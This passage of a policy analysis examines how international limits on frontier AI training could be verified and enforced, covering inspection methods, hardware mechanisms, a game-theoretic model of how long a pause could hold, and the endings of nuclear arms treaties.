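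Devices attached to network cables could copy a random sample of the data that passes between servers. Inspectors would compare the sample with the traffic expected from the declared work. This would give them more detail than a power meter, but the most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips. Sampling also works only if the data is unencrypted or the company shares the key, which could weaken the site's security.

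Inspectors could check a training run by repeating parts of it. Developers save copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors could pick two consecutive copies at random, repeat the training between them on a separate computer, and check whether the result nearly matches the later copy. A near match would be good evidence that the company did that part of the training.

Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of each run. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and they repeat 50. If the company invented 100 of the segments, the sample would miss all of them about once in 200 attempts. If it invented 10, the sample would miss all of them about 60 percent of the time. Re-running is therefore much better at catching a large false declaration than a small one.

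Repeating a training run may not give exactly the same result, even if the company's record is accurate, because chips can round numbers or order calculations differently. Inspectors have to allow some variation without accepting a false record. They could require the company to choose the model's starting values and the order of its data at random, in a way they can verify, and check that each saved copy performs especially well on the data most recently used to train it. Researchers have done only limited experiments on these safeguards. A fixed random order doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

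Chips could themselves record how a model was trained. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then sign a certificate stating which code and data produced the model. Timing a chip's responses to signals from servers in known places could also help confirm its location, since the response time limits how far away the chip can be. These features would give inspectors the most direct evidence, but they depend on a secret digital key in the chip, and existing chips are probably not secure enough to protect it from a determined state.

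In December, the inspectors total the year's results for the 11,600 connected chips. Suppose they have confirmed 94 million chip-hours of declared work and know that chips were switched off for another 3 million. That leaves about 4.6 million chip-hours unverified. Even at 45 percent of peak performance, those hours could support a training run of only about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the site passes.

A second site with the same amount of unexplained computing would change the conclusion, because the two together could exceed the cap. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by halving the unexplained computing that each check allows. The more sites a company has, the harder it would be to keep the total below the cap.

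### Staff and spies

Large AI projects involve many people who could notice a violation. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors in its report on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many electricians, builders and suppliers who would know about an undeclared data centre.

Under a whistleblower programme, employees could see parts of their employer's declaration and privately tell inspectors if something was wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies send many employees on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control, so that a visit doesn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. Financial rewards and offers of asylum might encourage people to come forward.

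Financial regulation provides a good precedent for rewarding whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded them about $600 million in 2023, with each reward worth 10 to 30 percent of the fines that the whistleblower's information helped to produce. But someone who reports accounting fraud usually has their government's support. If a government had ordered a secret training run, the whistleblower would be reporting their own country to foreigners, which takes much more courage.

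Interviews could reveal violations even if no employee intends to disclose them. Inspectors would ask several employees the same agreed questions and look for contradictions in their answers. Interviews need little preparation, but they can fail if only a small, loyal group knows the truth. They may also become less useful as AI does more of the engineering and projects need fewer people. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

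National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the suspected country's cooperation, by recruiting sources or intercepting communications. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than from its own inspections. However, an agency may be unable to reveal how it knows something, so other countries may have to take its word for it.

Countries without strong intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to expose the other's cheating. But this would give them little protection if both governments preferred to ignore violations.

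### Checking a model without revealing it

An inspector who can see enough to rule out cheating may also be able to steal the model. Its weights could be worth billions of dollars and might have military uses. The locations of the chips are much less sensitive. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could have helped an attacker. Neither gave the other its weapon designs, which are more like a model's weights.

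Scher and Thiergart point out that governments can reduce the need for new verification technology by giving inspectors more access. Foreign inspectors who can read all the code need hardly any new tools. If governments refuse that access, someone has to build tools that can confirm a fact about a model without revealing the model.

One such tool is Confidential Computing, which some AI chips already offer. The company and the inspectors first agree on a test program, then encrypt the model and the test questions so that only this program, on a particular chip, can use them. The chip runs the test and signs the result. If the system works as intended, inspectors never see the model and the company never sees the questions, which it could otherwise prepare for. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.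 Such a pilot shows that the process can work between partners, but the United States and China would each also have to worry that the other had tampered with the chip.

The inspectors and the company could instead re-run samples of training in a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that they guard together. The inspectors would supply and protect the computers, so they could trust the results. The company would control the surrounding room and everything that left it, so the inspectors could not take the model away.

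Verification can protect a company's model largely by releasing very little information about it. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about 16 trillion bits if each parameter uses 16, while a "pass" or "fail" is one bit. Even 1,000 such answers would be useless for copying the model, but a badly chosen question might still reveal something important about its design, so the company would need some say over the questions.

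Fixed tests are not enough, because an unexpected result may raise questions they don't cover. Human inspectors could investigate, but they would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues consider isolating volunteer inspectors or using AI agents whose memory the company could wipe afterwards. An AI auditor would be convenient, but both governments would first have to trust it.

The equipment that inspectors bring poses the same problem, because a power meter or network device could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design and take apart a random sample of the devices. They also see a case for keeping some test details secret, since a company that knows them all might find it easier to mislead inspectors.

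Companies and governments might trust inspectors from an international agency more than those from a rival state. But an agency would take longer to set up than a national inspection office and would lack a major power's intelligence services. A national office could reduce suspicion somewhat by hiring citizens of third countries to do the interviews.

### How the layers cover one another

No single method can reliably perform all four of the inspectors' checks. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers": features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. With supporting measures such as tracking chips from the factory, each layer is meant to cover all four checks, so the system could still work if one layer failed.

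If three layers of verification each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, at least one would catch it 87.5 percent of the time. The real figure could be much lower, because layers can fail for the same reason. For example, one dishonest supplier could compromise both the chips and the sensors, and a police state could silence both whistleblowers and the people inspectors wanted to interview.

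The best combinations therefore use methods that fail for different reasons. Defeating a technical check would require engineers, and any of them might reveal it. New chips could be designed to block unapproved work, but chips bought before the treaty would lack this feature, so inspectors would still need sales records and informants to find them. Meters could show that a site had been busy when its operator said it was idle, and inspectors could then ask the staff why.

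Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and recorded which methods each one includes:

| Method | What it mainly helps establish | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location registry | Where chips are | 7 |
| On-site inspectors | Where chips are and what they run | 7 |
| Tracking of chip production | How many chips exist | 6 |
| Inspections of suspicious sites | Whether anyone has broken the rules | 6 |
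| Satellite surveillance | Whether there are hidden sites | 6 |
| Power-use monitoring | Whether there are hidden sites | 5 |
| Limits on connections | What chips cannot run | 5 |
| Whistleblower protection | All of the above | 5 |
| Devices outside the chips | What chips run | 4 |
| Features inside the chips | What chips run | 4 |
| Interviews and human intelligence | All of the above | 4 |
| Re-running declared work | What chips ran | 3 |

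The eight proposals rely most on registries and inspectors, which need the least new technology. Two of them, Aguirre's and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, include no method for finding hidden sites. The number of proposals that include a method is a poor guide to how well it works, because some proposals are surveys of possible methods while others are plans for a treaty, and Scher co-wrote two of the eight.

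Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors can't establish what a site is running, they can simply have its power cut and check that it stays off. Scher and colleagues would make this easier by moving chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Switching off a site that runs hospital software or a bank's fraud checks would be very disruptive, which would give companies a reason to accept better monitoring. This fallback works only for chips that inspectors have found.

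The evidence for the six layers is still mostly theoretical. Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and outlined a plausible answer to every weakness they identified. Nobody has tested the whole system against a state trying to defeat it.

The six layers were also designed for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Running at 40 percent of peak for three months, 3,000 H100s perform about 10²⁵ operations, so the layers suit a treaty with a cap at or above that level. Network taps and features inside chips might also detect smaller violations, but the other layers would probably have difficulty doing so. MIRI's draft sets a cap a tenth as high and would need more precise checks than the six layers were designed for.

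## What is harder to verify, and how long the tools would take to build

A cap on large training runs is probably the easiest limit on frontier AI to check, because a large run uses thousands of chips for weeks. Other duties in the proposed treaties cover work that needs far fewer chips or that looks much like permitted work from the outside.

| Duty | Designs that depend on it | Why it is harder to check |
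|---|---|---|
| Use only approved models | Conditional treaties, CIGI's licensing tiers, waiting periods before internal use | A few chips can run a model, and the same chips can train one |
| Limit post-training | MIRI's draft, *A Narrow Path* | It can take little compute, and much of it can look like ordinary use |
| Register large clusters | MIRI's draft, limits on cluster speed | Developers can spread training over many sites |
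| Stop research on better algorithms | MIRI's draft | Researchers can test many ideas on a handful of chips |
| Delete or stop using a dangerous model | Miotti's 2023 draft, conditional treaties after a failed test | Nobody can prove that no copy remains |

### Deployment rules

Inspectors can easily check whether a company has released a model to the public, but checking whether the company uses it internally is much harder. Companies answer users' questions on the same H100-class chips they bought for training, as *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) points out, so finding such chips does not show how they are being used.

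The small number of chips needed to run a model is an even bigger problem. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. To be sure that nobody was using a banned model, inspectors would have to watch every cluster that could run it. Some of these clusters might be in military data centres that governments would not open to foreigners.

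Software can help distinguish training from other work by its power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. That would still produce many false alarms. If inspectors screened 10,000 jobs, of which 10 were forbidden training runs, and the software misclassified 5 percent of both forbidden and permitted jobs, it would flag nine or ten of the forbidden runs along with about 500 permitted jobs. The operators in those tests were also not trying to deceive anyone, and Ansari found no systematic test of how accurate the classifiers are when operators do.

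Researchers began working on this in 2026. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses 930 genuine and 680 adversarial five-second power recordings from an Nvidia H200 chip. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) went further by using recordings in which training was hidden inside a declared job of serving users. Both are laboratory studies, and conditions would be very different in a data centre whose owner wants to mislead inspectors.

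Inspectors could also examine what a model is asked to do. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that companies already screen requests for forbidden uses, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covered every request would be much harder. Alternatively, chips could be designed to run only models on an approved list. The closest precedent, software meant to stop people copying films and music, has a poor record.

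Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre, then monitoring it closely. This looks like the most practical option, because inspectors could watch a few known buildings instead of every chip in a country. But it works only if the security is in place before anyone copies the weights.

### Post-training and training across many sites

In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour the kinds of attempts that scored well. Generating the attempts involves the same kind of computation as answering users, so much of the training can look like ordinary deployment.

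Post-training can also take little compute. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data) typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training. For DeepSeek-V3, 1 percent would be about 3 × 10²² FLOP, which is below MIRI's post-training limit. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could do that in about 54 days. Large reinforcement learning runs can use far more compute, which makes them easier to notice.

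Of the four proposals with numerical thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two cover post-training. MIRI's draft limits the compute used for it, while *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for changes that make a model more capable. The licence rule is closer to what governments care about, but inspectors would have to test the model before and after each change, and test results are easy to dispute.

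A developer could also train a large model, never deploy it, and use its output to train a smaller model that falls below the threshold. If a treaty's duties began only at deployment, they would cover neither the large model, which was never deployed, nor the smaller one, which is under the threshold. Duties in conditional treaties therefore need to start when training does.

Developers can spread one training run across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that link their own large data centres from communities that train a model together over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Sites that large are hard to hide, so inspectors could find them and add up their computing power.

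Small sites are more worrying. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that developers could exceed the compute thresholds in existing laws and proposed treaties with clusters too small to require registration. He recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing, forensic accounting, and registration rules that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Accounting seems especially useful, because someone has to pay for the chips even if they are spread across many sites. It is still unclear whether training over slow connections can keep up with the frontier.

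### Research and copied weights

Scher cites a study by Barnett which found that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters, which inspectors would monitor. Scher suggests reviewing the code of training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret project could then invent a better algorithm but would have trouble using it at scale. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that their declared compute and methods don't explain.

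Scher lists 28 measures and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find secret projects. For known laboratories, he prefers automated review of code and of what AI models are asked to do. He also considers posting full-time auditors inside laboratories, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher co-wrote MIRI's draft, which contains the research limits, but is unsure how easily countries could verify them.

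If AI systems did most AI research, a secret project would need chips and a capable model but very few staff who could reveal it. However, people would object less to monitoring AI systems constantly than to monitoring scientists that way.

The capable model could be a copy. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A government could delete every copy of a model and still be unable to prove to a rival that it had done so.

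The difficulty of proving deletion is a more serious problem for a conditional treaty than for a cap, because a conditional treaty lets developers create a model before anyone decides whether it is too dangerous. To make a later pause credible, inspectors would have to help guard the weights from the start of training. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent developers from training such models at all. He works at MIRI, whose draft treaty would do that, but deletion is hard to prove whichever treaty one prefers.

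### Which hardware tools exist

Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some appear in more than one group because their simple versions are closer to use than their secure ones.

| Readiness | What exists | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working prototypes or products | Cloud providers' usage records, site power meters, customs data, physical inspections |
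| Near-term | Designs that need engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, software that checks a chip's location, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Plausible designs without working prototypes | Secure meters that count a chip's operations, proofs of training, off-switches built into chips |
| Speculative | Concepts only | Chips that need several governments' approval to start a training run, networking limits built into chips |

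The ratings are one researcher's reading of public literature, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead. The general pattern is still convincing, because most existing tools were built for billing, security or trade enforcement. An H100 already counts its operations, for example, but engineers designed the counters to find faults. Ansari considers them the weakest of the metering options against an owner determined to cheat.

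Two proposed designs would be more secure. One would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across a chip, each able to stop the chip from working. The other, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. As of April 2026, nobody had built either one and tested it against physical attack.

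Ansari is more worried about a state planting a hidden weakness during design or manufacture than about it tampering with individual chips. A state could not easily open and alter thousands of chips one at a time, but a weakness planted earlier would affect every chip in a production run. China would have an obvious reason to fear this in chips designed by American companies.

Cryptographic proofs, which could show that a computation followed the rules without revealing the model, are also far from ready for frontier training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a November review, gives measured costs for running models, light fine-tuning and small-scale training, and lists seven unsolved problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides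 trust. Inspectors would have raw evidence but would still have to establish whether the work was allowed.

### Development time and cost

The most widely used estimate for mechanisms inside chips comes from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security. According to Ansari, they expected leading chip companies to take 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, and another four years to pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If companies started in December 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

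Even that may be optimistic for a treaty. Four years might be enough for most of the world's computing to run on new chips, but the old ones would still exist. A party that hid even 0.4 percent of today's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips could exceed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, so inspectors would have to guard or destroy nearly all the old chips, or attach monitoring devices to them.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, which would avoid waiting for owners to replace their hardware. But if one device covered eight chips, technicians would have to fit nearly 7,000 devices a day to cover 20 million chips in a year. The designers of FlexHEG also say that strong physical security could take several more years.

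Published estimates cover only parts of the system. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne estimate that checking chip locations with a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. James Petrie, who designed the scattered security circuits, says they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area. Neither figure includes the cost of redesigning chips, slowing them down or replacing old ones, which would probably be far higher.

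The delay would also make verification with the hardware harder. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, it would fall about 400-fold by mid-2032. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would then have to drop to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ to give the same protection, and inspectors would have to find much smaller violations than they had planned for.

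Ansari adds that the tools depend on a few companies continuing to make nearly all advanced chips, since governments can require new features only from manufacturers they control. He thinks this leverage could weaken by about 2032 or last until about 2036. If those estimates are right, the hardware might be ready just as governments lose the power to require it.

### How much oversight arms control has had

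Many arms control agreements have done without inspectors. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database, dating from 1817 to 2021, into four levels of oversight:

- **Verified compliance:** an independent body has access and can confirm what states report.
- **Demonstrated compliance:** states report on themselves, and nobody checks.
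- **Consultation:** states can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
- **None:** the agreement provides no oversight.

Agreements with no oversight were the largest group, at nearly 40 percent. The researchers counted agreements, not weapons, so an obscure agreement counts as much as one covering thousands of warheads. A heading in the essay nevertheless applies the figure to "all regulated weapons". The count also doesn't show whether states complied less when nobody was checking.

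Wan and colleagues found 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The researchers conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. The need for vulnerability is more convincing than the need for trust. Washington and Moscow wanted inspectors largely because they did not trust each other, and the researchers themselves observe that the most durable systems arose when rivals had no other way to detect cheating.

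Who inspects depends heavily on the number of parties to a treaty. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors about 47 percent of the time. Under a bilateral 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. The United States and China could send their own engineers to inspect each other's largest data centres without first creating an inspection agency.

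Hiring those engineers would be difficult. Inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons agency also limits employment to seven years, so it loses experienced staff. Paying 100 AI inspectors at industry rates would cost $50 million to $300 million a year. Governments could afford that, since even $300 million would buy only about 10,000 H100s, but public pay rules might forbid it.

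A company could also start and finish a training run between inspections. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or roughly one per facility every five months. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

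They would also let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, because governments hesitate to accuse a state with a powerful patron. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand an inspection of a suspicious site.

### What a first agreement could check

Within months of a political decision, governments could begin checking compliance with people and existing records:

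- Inspectors could count chips at the largest declared sites and confirm that some were switched off.
- Officials could compare declarations with sales records, customs data and cloud providers' bills.
- Investigators could interview staff and open a protected channel for whistleblowers.
- Several employees at each company could sign statements that it was doing no forbidden work, with penalties for lying.

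These methods would suit a duty to report large training runs, a freeze on new data centres above a set size, or a high cap on training compute. They could also support a temporary halt in which companies switched off their largest clusters. They would not be enough for a low cap, a ban on internal use or limits on research.

Baker and colleagues argue that rivals may cooperate only if they can verify each other's compliance, because a country that restrains itself alone could fall behind. They expect that determined states could evade the monitoring devices until engineers make substantial progress. On this view, governments should develop and test the tools before they accept serious limits. Ansari warns against passing rules that depend on hardware nobody has built, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility.

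But Ansari opposes waiting for the ideal treaty. He would start with domestic rules based on existing records, move on to bilateral agreements, and later add inspections by an international body. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could feasibly be verified even if governments need verification very soon, provided those governments accept intrusive access. SALT I, which limited only what satellites could already see, is a precedent for starting early.

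The better order depends on what a country could gain by cheating. If it failed to report an incident, its rival would miss a warning but could still continue its own AI development. If it secretly broke a training cap, it could gain a large lead while its rival kept to the cap. Crude checks are a reasonable start for reporting duties, but a cap needs better ones if a country could gain a lot by breaking it.

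One risk of starting with weak checks is that governments may never strengthen them. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without inspectors, and it still has none. A first AI agreement could reduce this risk by committing the parties to joint trials of monitoring devices and setting a date for deciding which ones to adopt. Such trials could also begin without a treaty. Baker and colleagues recommend starting them through voluntary company commitments and national AI institutes, and paying outside experts to try to defeat the devices.

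## How an agreement is enforced and how it ends

Evidence of a violation is useful only if the other parties can still act on it. Suppose a country starts a secret training programme that would give it a decisive lead after twelve months. If inspectors discover it after five months, the others have seven months to respond. If they discover it after eleven, the others have one month, which may be less time than they need to restart their own laboratories.

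### When compliance pays

A government that is thinking of cheating has to compare three outcomes. If everyone complies, it gets the value of mutual restraint, C. If it cheats and nobody responds in time, it gets the larger value of a successful breakout, T. If the others find out in time and resume their own development, everyone is back in a race worth R, which is less than C. If the chance of being found out in time is *p*, cheating is worth *p*R + (1 − *p*)T on average. Complying is at least as good when:

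*p* ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through an example with two countries. Each values survival at 1 and control of the most advanced AI at 4, and expects half of that control unless one of them breaks out unopposed. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The three values are then:

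- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

The condition gives *p* ≥ 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they are far from certain to catch it, because a country that gets caught loses much more than it hoped to gain. But at that minimum detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would still go undetected about 68 percent of the time.

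The chance of detection depends on how often monitoring finds violations and how long it runs. If monitoring would find an average of *m* violations a month, the chance of finding at least one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32 percent, *mw* has to be at least 0.383. Over twelve months, an average of one finding every 31 months is enough. Over six months, monitoring would have to find violations twice as often.

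### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses this condition to ask how long a pause between a leader and a follower could last. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own, much slower research. It therefore needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped.

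In a simplified version with constant research speed, a follower's catch-up time is its original lag multiplied by (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*, where *u* is its progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If diffusion contributes four times as much as the follower's own research (*u* = 4), catching up takes about twice the original lag. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would catch up in a time equal to the original lag.

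Neither country improves its models during the pause, but Gan assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. A follower that began to cheat later would therefore have more chips and close the same gap faster. It would need 12 months if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after one year and 5.7 months if it began after two. Inspectors who took ten months to notice a violation would be quick enough at the start but too slow a year later.

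Gan measures the response window from the start of the cheating and subtracts the time the leader needs to restart, so detection has to happen within it. As the window shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive, until its burden outweighs the benefit of cooperation. In the example, cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and monitoring that produces *m* findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither will accept more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that intensity, deterrence needs a window of at least 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, both countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring to deter cheating.

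### How firm the 18.9 months are

The figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan chose the values placed on survival and control, and acknowledges that no evidence guides them. Gan also chose the monitoring cost. The table shows how far the date moves when one assumption changes.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the model stops applying |
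| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 60 percent of control in a race | 2.9 |
| The follower has the leader's compute and no diffusion | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
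| The countries are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never |

The follower in the main example is probably too weak to represent China, because its own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. On Miailhe's rough estimates, China has about a fifth as much AI computing capacity as the United States. Gan's formula for a follower without diffusion implies that a country with a fifth of the leader's compute, six months behind, would catch up in 8.7 months. The drawbacks of cooperation would then outweigh its benefits after about five months, or sooner with any diffusion.

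Gan also assumes that the follower overtaking the paused leader is a strategic defeat for the leader, which may make cheating look more attractive than it is. In the simulation, the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, even if it waits until the planned end of a 36-month pause. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to disable its rival.

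The model also leaves out false alarms and the secrets a country might lose to inspectors, both of which would make an agreement harder. Repeated renewals could make one easier, because each country would have future cooperation to lose. Even when conditions favour cooperation, the countries may still race, because neither wants to pause if it expects the other to advance.

Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft. Gan checked the result and accepts responsibility for it. A reader can check the compliance condition by hand, but the catch-up times come from a simulation, so other researchers should reproduce them before negotiators rely on them.

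Gan finds that the gap between two countries' AI models is a poor guide to how safe an agreement is, so governments would also have to watch how many chips each side was adding. Gan takes that growth as given, but a treaty could limit it. Scher and colleagues would let their proposed Executive Council cap yearly production of AI chips so that no country could build up a stockpile for a breakout. If the follower's compute stopped growing, its catch-up time in Gan's model would stop shrinking.

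### Penalties short of force

The first sign of cheating will often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could begin by asking for clarification, then investigate further, demand more intrusive checks at one site or a temporary shutdown of some clusters, or impose partial penalties. They would also have to find out whether a cloud provider or its customer was responsible and whether a government was behind it, and each step would use up part of the response window.

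MIRI's draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the government give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves, just as they could veto an inspection.

Cutting off a violator's chips looks like the most fitting penalty. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, as a last resort, governments could halt all production of new AI chips, because so few factories make them. This would weaken a violator over several years but could do little within six or twelve months, since the violator would keep the chips it had. Al Ramiah and colleagues would revoke licences that chips need to keep running, which could work much faster. However, the secure hardware this requires does not exist yet, and a government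 might fear that a rival would switch off its hospitals and banks in an unrelated dispute.

Sanctions are slow too. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept building weapons. The council could not impose sanctions on the United States or China, because both have a veto.

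The quickest response is for the other parties to resume development, which needs nobody's permission, but the threat works only if they would carry it out. In Gan's example, the leader would restart, because doing so recovers strategic value worth 1.2 against 0.8 in spending and added risk. But Gan's simulated race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, twice the figure in the example. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, and the follower knows it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research. The governments that fear AI most are therefore the least able to make this threat credible, and they have the strongest reason to look for another penalty.

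Countries that never join pose a similar problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China halted, the next closest developer would probably reach the current frontier in a couple of years. Under their draft, parties would refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders and would normally deny them chipmaking equipment. Parties could also stop outsiders from renting chips in their data centres or using their AI models. This pressure would work only while outsiders could not get chips elsewhere.

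### Protective actions and the risk of war

Article XII of MIRI's draft allows parties to take "protective actions" against any state that is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, whether or not that state has joined. These actions can include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, a government must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians, publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and stop once the threat is over. It cannot use the article to take territory or force regime change. The Executive Council reviews each action, but the acting government does not need its prior approval.

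A strike could start a war. Evidence of a secret programme might be wrong, and a country under attack might not believe that the attack was limited. Parties to the treaty would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but countries outside it would not have made that promise. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China do, and most of the world's AI computing capacity is on their territory.

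*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that enforcement might lead to war but argues that saving humanity would justify it. It also argues that leaders who understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence, and that a leader who did not understand it would still hesitate to defy a coalition of major powers that had warned clearly what it would do. Scher and colleagues add that countries would act in self-defence whatever a treaty said, so it is better to write down the limits.

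The case for written limits is sensible, and a united coalition could probably deter a small country. But that case is much weaker for a dispute between the United States and China. Either might see the other's warning as a pretext for crippling its AI industry, especially if it thought superintelligence was far off. A treaty between them would have to depend mostly on early detection and the threat to resume development.

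### How three arms treaties ended

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union had a term of fifteen years, which the parties could extend by five years at a time. When it expired in December 2009, its inspections stopped. Its successor, New START, did not enter into force until February 2011.

New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which Washington and Moscow agreed to in February 2021, according to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023. President Putin later offered to keep the main limits for another year, but Trump did not formally respond, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Trump wanted a better deal that included China,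 which refused to take part because its arsenal was much smaller.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Under the treaty, the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Six months later, the two sides were not in dialogue, according to a source in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

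The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. Inspections had already ended in 2001, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits.

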